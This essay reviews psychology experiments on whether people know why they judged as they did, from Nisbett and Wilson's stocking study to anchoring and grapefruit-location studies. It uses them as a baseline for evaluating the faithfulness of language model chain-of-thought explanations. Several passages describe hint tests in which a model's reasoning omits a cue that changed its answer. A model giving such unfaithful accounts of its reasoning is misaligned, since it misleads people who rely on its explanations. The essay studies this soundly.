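# Do people know why they judged as they did? Human self-explanation as a comparison for language model explanations

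## What it means to know why you judged as you did

People explain their own judgements every day, such as why they took a job or why they dislike a colleague. Since the 1970s, psychologists have tested how well these explanations match what actually influenced the person, and have often found that they match poorly. This research now also interests people who study language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, because these models also give fluent reasons for their answers. Researchers can show that a detail in a prompt changed a model's answer even though the model's explanation never mentions it. A common reply is that people also leave out things that influenced their judgements.

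The reply can serve as an excuse (nobody should ask of a program what people cannot manage) or as a yardstick, with human performance as the baseline for judging the model. Either use needs more than the general observation that people rationalise. People would have to fail on tests similar enough to the ones models face that the two error rates measure the same thing. Those who rely on the explanation would also have to tolerate errors at the human rate, and whether they can depends on what the explanation is for. In *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) ask whether critics hold models to too strict a standard, given how people behave, and answer no. To judge that answer, one needs to know exactly what people get wrong when they misreport their reasons, and how an experimenter could tell.

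### Results, reasons and causes

An answer to "Why did you choose that one?" can be about the result of someone's thinking, the reasons that would justify that result, or the causes that produced it.

People know a good deal about the results of their mental processes. In *Telling More Than We Can Know*, the paper behind much of the modern debate, Nisbett and Wilson (1977) grant that a person knows what he is attending to and what he senses, and that he knows more than an observer does about his emotions, evaluations and plans. They doubt that he knows the processes that produce these results. For example, someone asked for his mother's maiden name can recall it but usually cannot say how he did so. One acquaintance of theirs insisted that he could, saying he had first thought of his uncle's surname, which happened to be the same. Nisbett and Wilson reply that the uncle's surname was only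 an earlier result, and that how it came to mind is still unexplained.

If, on that answer, every step a person can describe is called a "result", then "process" means only what the person cannot describe, and no report could count against the theory. Experimenters avoid this problem by asking a narrower question that they can check, which is whether one particular feature of the situation affected the judgement.

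The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Reasons for Action* (2016) separates three kinds of reason: considerations that favour an act, considerations for which someone acts, and facts that explain the act without being either. In its example, a Chancellor brings in a tax on sugary drinks, and the fact that the tax will reduce child obesity is a good reason for it. A corrupt Chancellor may bring it in because her husband's low-sugar drinks company will profit. The tax is still just as justified, but reducing obesity was not her reason for it, and she is lying if she says it was.

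In everyday life, people can also sincerely give a good reason for a judgment that isn't its cause. A man comes home from a party and says he enjoyed it because he liked the people. Nisbett and Wilson suspect that such a man has asked himself why people in general enjoy parties, found a plausible answer, and then checked only that his six worst enemies weren't there. Suppose he enjoyed the party because of the band, and the same guests would have bored him without it. He did like the guests, which is a good reason to think well of a party, and he believes what he says, but his account of what caused his enjoyment is false. Conversely, an answer that does nothing to justify praise of the party, such as "I'd had two glasses of wine before anyone spoke to me", may fully explain it.

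Because of this ambiguity, some apparent misreports are weaker evidence against self-knowledge than they seem. A shopper who answers a "why" question by praising the cloth may be defending her choice rather than trying to explain what caused it. A careful experimenter therefore also asks directly about the suspected influence, as Nisbett and Wilson did with shoppers who had chosen among stockings.

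### How an experimenter can know better

The experimenter has an advantage over the man at the party because she can study many people and control what they encounter. She presents one feature of the situation, the cue, to a random half of the participants. Because chance alone decides who gets it, the two halves should have much the same mix of tastes, moods and histories. If their judgments then differ by more than chance would produce, the cue caused the difference. She can conclude this without knowing how the cue worked. Afterwards she asks the participants what influenced them and compares their explanations with this result.

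One of Nisbett and Wilson's own studies shows how far the two can diverge. Participants watched an interview with a college teacher who spoke English with a European accent. Half saw him warm and enthusiastic, half saw him rigid and distrustful of his students. Most of the people who saw the warm version rated his appearance, mannerisms and accent as attractive, while a majority of those who saw the cold version found the same three things irritating. Both groups denied that their liking for the man had coloured these ratings. The viewers of the cold version went further and said that his looks, mannerisms and accent had made them like him less, which turns the causal order around. (A warm performance and a cold one might well differ in mannerisms, so the looks and the accent carry this argument better.)

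People also make the opposite error of naming an influence that had no effect. In another of the studies, 152 students read a scene from John Updike's novel *Rabbit, Run* in which a drunken mother accidentally lets her baby drown. Some copies included a graphic description of the baby's messy crib. Average ratings of emotional impact differed between the two versions by less than a tenth of a point on a seven-point scale, yet 86 per cent of the students who read the crib passage said it had increased the impact. Nisbett and Wilson concede that the students may have sensed that the experimenter expected an effect. People don't always make this error. When a badly focused projector blurred a film without changing the viewers' ratings, most viewers correctly said the blur had not affected them, though 27 per cent thought it had lowered at least one rating.

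Such studies can't establish a general human error rate, because Nisbett and Wilson say they picked situations in which they expected people to be wrong. They add that their own guesses about which cues would influence people were no better than the participants' reports. Their selection was therefore less effective than they intended, but it still isn't a fair sample of daily life.

### Why a group difference does not pick out individuals

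The effect of a cue on a person is the difference between the answer they would give with it and the answer they would give without it. Each person gives only one of these answers. A randomised comparison estimates the average effect across the group, but different combinations of individual effects can produce the same average.

Suppose 100 people choose between two jackets with no cue, and 30 take the blue one. Another 100 choose with a cue that favours blue, and 50 take it. Ignoring sampling error, the cue raised the count by 20, but we can't tell from the totals which of the 50 chose blue because of it. If the cue only ever pushes people towards blue, 30 of them would have taken the blue jacket anyway, and each of those 30 would be right to say that the cue did not change their choice.

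Even the 20 is a net figure. A heavy-handed cue may put some people off, and if it drove away ten who would otherwise have taken the blue jacket, it must have drawn in 30 others. At the extreme, it drove away all 30 who would have taken blue without it and drew in all 50 who took blue with it. So between 20 and 50 of the people wearing blue chose it because of the cue, and the data do not show how many or which ones.

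The group result can still show that some people are wrong about what influenced them. If all 50 deny that the cue changed their choice, at least 20 of them are wrong, although the experimenter cannot identify any of them. If exactly 20 say that it did, the total matches the group result, but they might not be the people whose choices changed. Near-unanimous denial of a large effect is therefore much stronger evidence of misreporting than a mixed set of answers.

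The wording of the experimenter's question also matters. Nisbett and Wilson admit that in the studies where a cue did have an effect, it may often have been necessary for a response but not sufficient. Participants could then be right that something else counted for more, but wrong if they said the cue made no difference. Some participants may also have known quite well what influenced them and kept quiet to avoid looking foolish.

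### Introspective access and its rivals

Even when a person names the right cause of a judgment, we can ask how they knew it. Introspective access is knowledge of one's own mental process that does not come from inference, general beliefs or watching one's own behaviour. Philosophers disagree about what else it requires. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Introspection* (2010) gives three minimum conditions: introspection must aim at knowledge of a mind, of one's own mind only, and of what is happening there now or was happening a moment ago. Many philosophers also want the knowledge to be direct, which rules out learning that you are angry by seeing your face in a mirror.

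The mirror analogy fits one rival account, on which people infer their mental states from their own behaviour. If you keep driving across town for Thai food, you might conclude that you like it, and a friend who noticed the trips could conclude the same.

Nisbett and Wilson favour another rival explanation, which is that people draw on general beliefs. They hold that a person who has to say what influenced his response in effect considers whether that kind of influence would plausibly lead to that kind of response. They call the belief he uses an a priori causal theory because he already holds it, independently of the case at hand. It may come from an explicit rule ("I stopped because the light was changing"), his culture's unspoken assumptions, or what he has noticed in the past. Many such theories are true. If a stranger hits you, you will correctly say that you dislike him because he hit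 you.

A correct self-report therefore does not establish introspective access. Researchers usually address this with an observer control, a comparison group that hears only a description of the situation and guesses what caused the participants' responses. On Nisbett and Wilson's criterion, participants show awareness of an influence only if their reports are more accurate than the observers' guesses. Even a more accurate report may not come from introspection, however. A man who knows that he has always hated being slapped on the back by strangers can explain his irritation better than an observer can, using only his memory of past irritations.

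Psychologists call it confabulation when a person's causal theory leads them to sincerely give an explanation that does not match what produced their behaviour. The term comes from clinical work. *Coherent Without Grounding, Grounded Without Success* (2026) describes patients with certain brain lesions who give confident, coherent and false accounts of why they did something, and stresses that they are not lying. The man at the party confabulates in a milder way, since everything he says about the guests is true. It is unsettled whether a language model can be sincere, so "unfaithful" is the safer word for models.

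### The same questions put to a model

A model can explain its answer in a chain of thought, the reasoning text it writes before answering, or in a post-hoc explanation, which it writes afterwards. Nisbett and Wilson's participants gave post-hoc explanations, seconds or minutes after they had responded. The terms can be confusing because researchers also find "post-hoc rationalisation" inside chains of thought, meaning text that comes before the answer but defends a conclusion that something else had already settled. Arcuschin, Janiak and colleagues (2025), in *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful*, apply the term to models with a systematic bias that does not appear in their reasoning.

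Faithfulness is the degree to which an explanation reflects what produced the answer. Barez and colleagues call an explanation faithful if it identifies all the causally important factors and correctly describes how they work together. It doesn't have to list every internal computation, but the answer must depend on the steps it does list. They also require the reasoning to be sound, though they grant that a model can reason badly and describe its bad reasoning accurately. For a comparison with people, it seems best to drop the soundness requirement, because someone who admits to a foolish motive is still explaining their judgment truthfully.

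A hint test adapts the human experiment for a model. The researcher asks the model a question with and without a hint. For example, she might add the false line "5 cm + 12 cm + 13 cm = 32 cm" to a problem about the perimeter of a triangle. If the hint changes the answer to 32, she reads the chain of thought to see whether the model acknowledges the hint, that is, mentions it as an influence. The hint corresponds to the cue in the human experiment, the run without it to the control group, and the chain of thought to the interview afterwards.

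Barez and colleagues point out that a model can acknowledge the hint and still give an unfaithful explanation, because the rest of its reasoning may have played no part in its answer or may omit other causes. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) describes hint tests as planting one known cue and measuring one behaviour chosen in advance. The classic experiments on people are about as narrow. A shopper who denies that the position of a pair of stockings swayed her has answered one question about one cue, and she may still be right about how the price affected her choice.

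## Position: four identical pairs of stockings

Nisbett and Wilson recruited passers-by on commercial premises for what looked like a consumer survey. In one study, 378 people looked at four different nightgowns. In another, 52 people looked at four identical pairs of nylon stockings. An interviewer asked each person which item was the best quality and then why they had chosen it. In both studies, people chose the right-most item far more often than if position had made no difference. They chose the right-most stockings almost four times as often as the left-most.

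Nobody gave position as a reason. When interviewers asked directly whether it could have had an effect, almost everyone said no, usually with a worried glance. Nisbett and Wilson took the glance to mean that people thought they had misunderstood the question or were dealing with a madman.

The two psychologists found the position effect by accident, after trying and failing to sway people with the smell of the stockings. This counts slightly in the study's favour, because they had picked most of their situations expecting people to misreport them, and they can't have picked position for that reason. But a study planned around position would probably have asked people how they compared the four pairs, and critics have emphasised that this one didn't.

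### Counting the denials

The 1977 article gives only the four-to-one ratio. Wilson and Nisbett published a fuller account in 1978, and *Right-side Bias in Choosing an Item from Identical Objects*, by Nakajima, Kurokawa and Masutani, quotes the percentages from that account. They correspond to the following numbers of people.

| Position on the table | Share of choices | People (of 52) | Equal share | Difference |
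|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left-most | 12% | 6 | 13 | −7 |
| Second from left | 17% | 9 | 13 | −4 |
| Third from left | 31% | 16 | 13 | +3 |
| Right-most | 40% | 21 | 13 | +8 |

If position made no difference, people should have chosen each pair about 13 times out of 52. They chose the right-most pair eight more times than that and the pair next to it three more times, so position must have changed at least 11 of the choices. Even if all 52 people denied that position influenced them, as many as 41 could have been right.

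So the figures show only that at least about one denial in five was false. As with the jackets, position may have changed many more choices in ways that cancelled out. Chance alone would produce a spread this uneven in only about one in 70 samples of 52 people, so the effect is probably real. But the estimate is rough, because with a sample of this size the true excess on the right could be anything from a couple of people to about 15.

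The equal share is an assumption, too. A researcher can leave a hint out of a prompt, but four pairs of stockings have to lie somewhere, so there was no group of shoppers who chose without positions. (With goods that differ, she can at least shuffle the order, as researchers do when they test language models for position bias.)

The reasons shoppers gave for their choices are less credible than their denials that position influenced them. The pairs were identical, so each of the 52 choices must have depended on something other than a difference between the stockings, such as position, the light or which pair the shopper touched last. A shopper could have been right that position did not sway her, but not that she chose her pair because it was better made.

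Later studies suggest that position often matters, but that the position people favour depends on the setting. Nakajima and his colleagues photographed three adjacent bins of chopsticks in a Japanese university cafeteria and estimated that customers took an average of 66 pairs from the left bin, 86 from the middle and 129 from the right. In supermarkets that stocked the same product in four rows, shoppers took 127, 143, 165 and 181 items from left to right, a much smaller difference than with the stockings. An earlier Californian study found that people favoured the middle row, and a repeat of the stocking study gave mixed results. Nakajima and his colleagues think the hand people use may explain some of this. In an earlier experiment, researchers placed a blood-pressure cuff so that people were more likely to use a particular hand. Those who used the right hand took 62 per cent of their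 items from the right-most row, and those who used the left took 63 per cent from the left-most.

Nobody asked the cafeteria's customers to explain their choices. But because the results vary so much, a shopper could hardly have known from general experience that she was likely to favour the right-most pair.

### Why position doesn't come to mind

On Nisbett and Wilson's theory, when someone asks the shopper why she chose a pair, she consults her general experience. The reasons she gives, the knit, the sheerness and the weave, come from her a priori causal theories about stockings.

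They compare this to a mistake that Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman described in judgements of probability. People asked whether a man is likely to be a librarian tend to judge by how well he fits their picture of a librarian, and ignore how few librarians there are. In the same way, the weave fits our picture of a reason for liking stockings, and a place on a table doesn't. People can do this even for a combination of cause and effect they have never met before, by asking whether the two seem alike.

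People must also think of a cause before they can judge whether it is plausible. Questions about an object draw attention to it and away from its surroundings, so people don't think of its position. They also find it absurd when an interviewer suggests that position affected their choice. Nisbett and Wilson, who credit Tversky with the idea, put position in a class they call the mechanics of judgment, along with the order in which people see things, contrast with what came before, and many anchoring effects.

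In the study of the badly focused film, another group watched while a power saw ran in the corridor. The noise had no detectable effect on their ratings, but when the experimenter asked, 55 per cent said it had lowered at least one of them. These viewers made the opposite error to the stocking shoppers, who denied a real influence. Both errors make sense if people answer by judging whether an influence is plausible, because noise seems like a reason to enjoy a film less, but a place on a table doesn't seem like a reason to prefer a stocking.

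The theory also predicts that people will report accurately when the real cause comes readily to mind, when it is a plausible cause of the response, and when there are few plausible rivals that had no effect. Nisbett and Wilson find these conditions in a line of experiments on learning. A participant says whatever words come to mind, and the experimenter murmurs "good" or "uh huh" after, say, each plural noun. Participants begin to produce more plural nouns, and the setting offers almost no other plausible cause. Early investigators thought participants did this without being aware of the connection, but later ones questioned them at length and found that everyone who had learned could name it.

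Lengthy questioning may have given participants the idea, but a variation by Rosenfeld and Baer is evidence that this isn't the whole explanation. Their participant believed he was the experimenter, while the person he thought he was studying was rewarding his behaviour. Extensive questioning could have given him the idea just as easily, but he reported no connection between his behaviour and the rewards.

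Nisbett and Wilson also argue that shoppers don't know position affects their choice, because if they knew, they would correct for it and the effect would vanish. This argument is less convincing, because a shopper who can't tell the four pairs apart loses nothing by taking the last one and could do so knowingly. It may hold for someone hiring staff, who has a lot to lose by favouring the last candidate she saw.

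### Position, or the order of comparison?

The psychologists Newell and Shanks (2014) make the most detailed criticism of the study in *Unconscious influences on decision making*. They think the interviewers asked about the wrong thing. Wilson and Nisbett had confirmed that people examined the stockings from left to right. Suppose a shopper compares each pair with the one before and prefers the new pair if it is no worse. Because the pairs are identical, she ends up with the last. Position has affected her choice only by setting the order of the comparisons, and every comparison was about quality. On this account, she is right to say that she chose on quality and to deny that position swayed her.

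Newell and Shanks, who credit the argument to a 1978 reply by Smith and Miller, distinguish the proximal cause of a choice, the information that triggers it at the time, from earlier, distal causes. Your mother may have told you as a child that spinach is full of iron, and you now order it because you believe it is healthy. Even if you have forgotten what she said, you give the proximal cause correctly when you say you ordered spinach because it is healthy. In their other example, a woman sees one apartment a day from Monday to Thursday and takes Thursday's. It would be odd to say that the day of the week had unconsciously influenced her.

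Newell and Shanks argue that to show an unconscious influence, Nisbett and Wilson would have had to find people denying that they compared the pairs in sequence, and nobody asked them that. This is a failure of relevance, one of Newell and Shanks's four standards for any test of awareness. A relevant test asks only about information that bears on the behaviour. A test should also be reliable, so that pressures which played no part in the choice, such as the wish to look sensible, don't affect the answers. It should be immediate, because people forget. And it should be sensitive, giving people the same reminders when they answer as they had when they acted. The stocking study does well on immediacy, since the interviewers asked as soon as people had chosen, and probably on sensitivity if the stockings were still on the table. It is weaker on relevance and, as we will see, on reliability.

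The sequential rule is a reasonable guess about what the shoppers were doing, but it doesn't fit all of them. If everyone had followed it strictly, all 52 would have taken the right-most pair, but 31 did not. Some may have applied it loosely, sometimes imagining a difference that made them prefer an earlier pair.

The rule also doesn't make the shopper's explanation true. If she takes the last pair because she finds it no worse than the third, then the pairs tied on quality and their order broke the tie. She would have described her choice well if she had said "they all seemed the same, so I took the last", but the claim that the last pair had the better weave is false. The spinach eater can defend what she ordered with a belief that is true whatever its origin, whereas the shopper's only basis for believing her pair superior is the order in which she examined them. The apartment example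 hides this problem because apartments differ. If the woman would have taken whichever apartment she saw last, her account of its lovely kitchen omits that fact, which her partner might want to know.

A philosopher who commented on Newell and Shanks accepts much of their case but asks why none of the shoppers mentioned the sequential rule if they were using it, and why they insisted that their pair was better.

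Shanks and Newell keep the distinction in their reply to the commentators, *The Primacy of Conscious Decision Making*, and say that a forgotten distal cause is irrelevant if it led to a belief that the person can report. They also concede that many tests of awareness may pick up knowledge that people constructed after deciding, which weakens the remedy they propose. If a shopper had told an interviewer "I compared each one with the last", she might have remembered doing it or worked out that she must have. A better question would have improved the stocking study, but it would not have shown whether the answers came from memory or inference.

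In another commentary, Sher and Winkielman (2014) agree that evidence for unconscious influence can be no stronger than the measure of what people can report, but they think Newell and Shanks understate the existing evidence. They add that researchers in this field have an incentive to see nonexistent effects on behaviour and to miss real signs of awareness. Shanks and Newell wholeheartedly endorse this point.

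### Embarrassment, and choices without reasons

Nisbett and Wilson concede that some participants may have kept quiet to avoid looking foolish, and they use this study as their example. The interviewer had asked for an opinion on quality, so a shopper who knew that she had simply taken the last pair would have had to admit that she didn't have one. The shoppers' worried glances suggest that the question puzzled them, which is not quite what one would expect of people hiding an embarrassing truth, but this is the investigators' own reading of their faces.

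The philosopher who asked why nobody reported the rule suspects that the set-up invited confabulation. There was no good reason to prefer any pair, so any reason people gave was bound to be wrong. Judging introspection by such a case is like testing colour vision in near darkness and concluding that people can't see colours. Introspection might be very reliable when people have a reason, and they might fall back on plausible theories only when they look for a reason and find none. The philosopher admits that this would be hard to test, because the experimenter would need to know the person's real reason.

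The nightgowns are a partial answer, because they differed from one another and the 378 people who judged them could have had real reasons for their choices. Position still affected the result, and nobody mentioned it. But the 1977 article gives no figures for the nightgowns and doesn't say whether the interviewers moved them around. If the same gown stayed on the right throughout, people might have chosen it because it was nicer.

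*Telling Just What We Know* (*Philosophy*, 2025) disputes the conclusion others have drawn from the stockings study, that we can't trust introspection about how we decide. It argues that sceptics treat the psychological causes of a mental process as the target of introspection, when the target is the process itself. It says they also confuse introspection with reasoning about oneself and with looking back afterwards.

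This argument defends introspection by narrowing what it is supposed to reveal. A shopper may have known that she was comparing, hesitating and then settling on the last pair, without knowing that its position on the table had influenced her. The stocking experiment therefore doesn't show that people have no awareness of their own deciding. Nisbett and Wilson claim only that whatever access people had in their experiments was not enough to produce accurate reports seconds or minutes later. They allow that people might do better if an experimenter coached them in introspection or interrupted them while they were choosing. Still, the interviewer had asked what led to the shopper's choice, and her answer would have misled anyone who relied on it.

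### Grapefruit in the wrong aisle

A fairer test uses a cue that people have no reason to be ashamed of using. Jacoby and Galak (2016) report such a test in *The Influence of Contextual Cues in Judgment Formation*. It began as evidence in a lawsuit between two American food companies. One had started selling preserved grapefruit in clear plastic tubs on supermarkets' chilled produce shelves, and the other feared that shoppers would think it was fresh.

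Interviewers recruited 405 people in shopping malls in eight cities, all of whom expected to buy cut fruit within the month. Neither they nor the interviewers knew what the study was for. Each person watched a one-minute video of a walk through a supermarket to the product, then handled the product and said whether the fruit was fresh or preserved. It was always preserved. Of the 103 people given a chilled tub from the fresh produce section, 52 per cent called the fruit fresh. So did 32 per cent of the 99 given the same tub at room temperature from the canned food aisle, and 21 per cent of the 203 given a can from that aisle.

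These cues carry real information, unlike a place on a table. Shops do keep fresh fruit with other fresh produce, and when the interviewers asked afterwards, 69 per cent of the participants said that being sold in that section suggested cut fruit was fresh. These participants evidently had the right causal theory and no reason to hide it.

Few of them applied it to themselves. Of the 128 people who called the fruit fresh, 81 explained that it looked fresh, 32 mentioned the packaging and two mentioned the location. The clearest comparison is between the two groups who saw the same fruit in tubs. Moving the tub to the chilled produce section raised the share of "fresh" answers by 20 percentage points, or about 21 people out of 103. So at least 21 of the 54 people in that group who called the fruit fresh did so because of its location or temperature, which the study always changed together.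 None of the 54 gave the location as a reason.

However, they had only left the location out of their answers. The interviewers asked what made them say so, whether they could say more, and whether there was anything else, but never asked whether the location had influenced them. Some might have agreed that it had.

The answers about appearance are also better than Jacoby and Galak allow when they count it as a failure of insight to mention the fruit instead of the packaging. A see-through tub can sway people by showing them the fruit, and then "it looked fresh" is a good account of the immediate cause. This defence works for the location only if the produce section made the fruit seem juicier, because the fruit looked the same in both aisles.

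People who gave the opposite answer mentioned the location more often. In the group whose tub came from the canned food aisle, 50 people said the fruit was preserved. By the same arithmetic, at least 18 of them gave that answer because of the aisle or the temperature, and 12 gave the location as a reason. A plastic tub of fruit is an odd sight among the tins, which may be why they thought of the location.

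Jacoby and Galak find it perplexing that people overlook a cue whose meaning they understand. This is a problem for a theory on which people report whatever seems plausible, but less of one if plausible causes compete. When people can see the fruit, its appearance is the obvious thing to mention, so they mention that instead of the shelf. The results for cans support this, since 101 of the 122 people who held a can and said its contents were preserved cited the packaging. Even so, 15 of the 42 who thought the canned fruit was fresh cited the fruit's appearance, although they couldn't see it. Perhaps they meant a picture on the label.

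## Anchors and memorised words: counting who was influenced and who said so

With the grapefruit, subtracting one group's answers from another's gave an estimate of how many people the cue had influenced. Nisbett and Wilson made the same kind of estimate in a memory experiment, then compared it with the number of people who said the cue had influenced them. They were curious about moments when two people start humming the same tune at once, and suspected that something both had just encountered triggers the same associations in each without either noticing.

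Eighty-one male psychology students memorised a list of word pairs. Eight of the pairs were each chosen to make a particular word more likely later on. For example, a student who had learned "ocean-moon" should be readier to say "Tide" when asked to name a detergent. All eight pairs raised the share of students who gave the target word, on average from 10 to 20 per cent.

Immediately afterwards, the experimenters asked the students why they had given each answer. Nearly all of them could recall nearly all the word pairs, but they almost never gave one as a reason. They said that Tide was the best-known detergent, that their mother used it, or that they liked the box. When the experimenters asked specifically about the pairs, about a third of the students said the pairs had probably affected their answers.

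The students' reasons may have been partly true. About one in ten gave the target word without a pair to prompt them, so the pair may only have made some students more likely to name a brand they already had in mind.

### The awareness ratio

Nisbett and Wilson doubted that even the students who accepted the suggestion really knew it was true. For each target word they calculated an awareness ratio, which is the number of people who reported an influence divided by the number whom the cue had influenced. They could count the first group. They estimated the second by taking the number of cued students who gave the target word and subtracting the number of uncued students who gave it. (Researchers who plant hints in a language model's prompt need a similar correction, because some answers change by chance.)

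Suppose 100 students learn the word pair "ocean-moon" and 100 do not. If 25 of the first group and 15 of the second say "Tide", the pair accounts for about ten answers. If four students say that the pair influenced them, the awareness ratio is four divided by ten, or 40 per cent. If 20 say so, the ratio is 200 per cent, and about ten of them are wrong, assuming the pair didn't stop anyone from saying "Tide".

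The actual ratios ranged from 0 to 244 per cent. For at least one word, nobody reported an influence even though the cue had made that word more common. For another, almost two and a half times as many people reported an influence as the cue had probably affected. As with the jackets, even a ratio of 100 per cent would not have shown that the people who reported an influence were the ones the cue had affected.

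The ratios are also imprecise. If about half of the 81 students learned any given pair, a rise from 10 to 20 per cent is a difference of about four people. Two more students saying "Tide" by chance would change the denominator by half, so some of the spread between the eight words must be luck.

The overall figures are less damning. On average, the pairs accounted for half of the target words that cued students gave. It isn't clear whether the third who accepted an influence were a third of all the students or only of those who had given a target word. If the latter, there were about two-thirds as many admissions as real influences.

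More strikingly, before the direct question, the students hardly ever named the word pair as a cause, although they remembered it well. Their later agreement may show only that they found the idea plausible, since anyone told that "ocean-moon" might have made them think of Tide can see how it would. A chain of thought is closer to the unprompted answer, because nobody has asked the model about the hint.

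### The same report, whatever the influence

An anchor is a number or example that people meet before making an estimate and that pulls the estimate towards itself, by a little or a lot. In Tversky and Kahneman's 1974 experiment, people spun a rigged wheel and then estimated what percentage of United Nations members were African countries. They guessed about 25% when the wheel stopped at 10 and about 45% when it stopped at 65.

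Nisbett and Wilson describe an unpublished study by Borgida, Nisbett and Tversky that asked people how much an anchor had affected them. Sixty psychology students guessed how University of Michigan students had behaved, on average, in three experiments. Some first learned what one "randomly chosen subject" had done, and some of these also watched a short interview with that person. The researchers expected the video to strengthen the anchor, but found only weak evidence that it did.

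The anchoring did vary. In some cases the students' guesses clustered closely around what the one person had done. In others they were, if anything, slightly more scattered than the guesses of students who had not heard about anyone. Yet the students reported relying moderately on that person's behaviour in all cases.

It is hard to call any single report of "moderate" reliance wrong, because nobody knows how much influence the word stands for. Comparing reports across experiments avoids this difficulty, because if the real influence ranges from huge to nothing, accurate reports should vary too, whatever scale people have in mind. The students seem instead to have reported how much they thought one example ought to count. But Nisbett and Wilson give no figures for either the anchoring or the reports, and with only 60 students in several groups, the study could easily have missed modest differences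 in the reports.

### Anchored people who deny it

Wilson, Houston and colleagues (1996), in *A New Look at Anchoring Effects*, used numbers that were no evidence about the right answer, whereas one student's behaviour is at least some evidence about the average. In one of their five studies, with 549 participants, they gave students an identification number between 1928 and 1935 on a sticky note and said they had picked it at random. The students copied the number down and checked a detail such as its ink colour or whether it was greater than 100, supposedly to find out which questions to answer. Then they estimated how many physicians the local phone book listed. A control group received no number.

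Students tended to give higher estimates when the check required more attention. The researchers then asked them how much writing down the number had influenced their estimate, on a nine-point scale with "had no effect" at its midpoint. Of the students who had received a number, 79 per cent chose the midpoint. Their estimates averaged 322 physicians, against 221 in the control group, so the number had raised their estimates by about a hundred on average, even though they reported no effect.

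Another study better disguised the connection between the numbers and the question. Students copied numbers close to 4,500 for what they thought was handwriting research, then filled in a health questionnaire that seemed to come from the medical school. It asked how many current students at their university would get cancer in the next 40 years. Of those who had copied numbers, 86 per cent said that doing so had not affected their answer. Within this group, students who had copied five pages of numbers guessed 3,110 on average, while those who had copied one page guessed 1,402.

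Wilson and colleagues also warned students that a number in one's head can influence the next answer, and told some of them in which direction. Every group with an anchor still gave higher estimates than the control group. Even students who said the anchor had not affected them estimated 365 physicians on average, compared with 219 in the control group. Students who heard the warning late in the task rated other people as more susceptible, but no version of the warning changed how students rated themselves. Like the shoppers who knew that fresh fruit belongs in the produce section, they had a correct general belief but did not apply it to themselves.

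How often people deny an anchor's influence depends on the situation, however. In a small study with a restaurant dinner as a prize for accuracy, only five of the 22 students given an anchor said that it had no effect. Students who could win the dinner by estimating the number of physicians thought the anchor had affected them less than it would affect others, while those whose prize depended on a different question thought it had affected them more. Wilson and colleagues found no sign that the anchor actually affected the two groups differently.

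Students with higher estimates also tended to report more influence from the anchor. They may have had some sense of its effect, or they may have inferred from their own high answer that something had raised it. Wilson and colleagues leave both possibilities open and accept that some participants may have been aware of the influence.

### Anchored people who admit it

A later trial seems to contradict these results. Lewinson and Katz (2020), in *Influencing Pain Inferences Using Random Numerical Anchoring*, analysed answers from 385 people recruited online. Everyone read about Steve, who has chronic leg pain after a car crash. Most then spun a virtual wheel that the researchers had secretly programmed, and rated Steve's pain from 0 to 10. If the wheel landed on a number, they said whether his pain was higher or lower than that number before rating it. Afterwards the researchers asked whether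 the wheel had influenced the rating.

| Group | People | Median pain rating | Said the wheel influenced them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wheel stopped at 8 | 102 | 8 | 36 (35%) |
| Wheel stopped at 2 | 93 | 6 | 19 (20%) |
| Wheel with letters, stopped at C or I | 102 | 7 | 17 (17%) |
| No wheel, then a second rating after an 8 | 87 | 7, then 7 | 19 (22%) |

The numbers shifted the ratings. Among people who said the wheel had influenced them, the median rating was 8 for those who had spun an 8 and 6 for those who had spun a 2. Among people who denied any influence, the differences between the four groups were not statistically significant. Lewinson and Katz conclude that anchoring occurred only in those who reported it.

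This claim is too strong. If the wheel had no effect on the deniers, differences this large would arise by chance about 7 per cent of the time, just above the usual cut-off of 5 per cent. That is weak evidence that the wheel influenced them, not evidence that it didn't.

People may also have inferred the wheel's influence from their answers, a possibility Lewinson and Katz themselves raise. Suppose nobody in the trial can notice the influence, and each person answers the question about it by comparing their rating with the number on the wheel. Of the people who spun an 8, someone who rated the pain at 8 says yes and someone who rated it at 5 says no. The people who say yes will then look strongly anchored, and the people who say no will hardly look anchored at all, although none of them knows anything about their own thinking.

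The results from the fourth group give this idea some support. These people rated Steve's pain before seeing any number, then spun an 8 and rated it again. The 19 who said the number had influenced them gave higher second ratings than the rest of the group, but their ratings had not changed detectably since the first round. Lewinson and Katz suggest that these 19 people may have thought the pain was worse to begin with.

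The same sorting would have made the effect Wilson and colleagues found among deniers look smaller. If students with high estimates tend to admit an influence, those who deny it should have unusually low estimates. The deniers' estimates were still well above the control group's, so sorting cannot explain that result.

The wheel also used the same 0 to 10 scale as the pain rating. An inattentive online participant could enter the number he had just seen and then truthfully say that it had influenced him. Lewinson and Katz mention this possibility too, and 40 of the 102 people who spun an 8 did rate the pain at exactly 8, compared with 18 of the 102 who spun a letter. Their other suggestion, that the anchors in earlier studies were not completely random, is less convincing because Wilson and colleagues had told students that their identification numbers were completely random.

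The ratings that Lewinson and Katz published give a rough awareness ratio for this trial. Of the people who spun an 8, 55 rated the pain at 8 or more. About 32 would have done so if they had answered like the groups that saw no number, so the wheel raised the ratings of at least 23 people to that level. Since 36 people said it had influenced them, the ratio is about 160 per cent. Among those who spun a 2, a similar calculation suggests that the wheel lowered the ratings of about 18 people to 6 or less, and 19 reported an influence.

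About one in six of those who spun a letter also said that it had influenced them, which may explain why people seem, if anything, too willing to report an influence on these figures. If one in six would say yes whatever the wheel showed, the 8 led only about 19 more people to report an influence, compared with the 23 it influenced, and the 2 led three or four more, compared with the 18 it influenced. The counts are small and leave out people who moved without crossing the line, but they show how much the answer depends on knowing how often people report an influence that isn't there.

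### Claiming an influence that was not there

The letter C has no obvious bearing on how much Steve's leg hurts. Lewinson and Katz think people may have assumed the wheel mattered because the researchers included it and then asked about it.

Nisbett and Wilson had already found claims of this kind in three studies, including those with the Updike scene and the power saw. In the Updike study, they varied a passage describing the baby as well as the one describing the messy crib. The passage about the baby made no detectable difference to the scene's emotional impact, but two-thirds of those who read it said it had made a difference, and most of these said it had increased the impact. Students whose copies lacked both passages predicted almost exactly the effects that the other students reported. Reading a passage therefore seems to have given people no extra insight into its effect.

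In the third study, 75 students read a description of an experiment with intense electric shocks and predicted how much shock they would take. Some descriptions included the reassurance that the shocks would do "no permanent damage". The phrase made no difference to the predictions, but most of the students who read it said it had affected theirs. More than 80 per cent of those who reported an effect said it had made them willing to take more shock.

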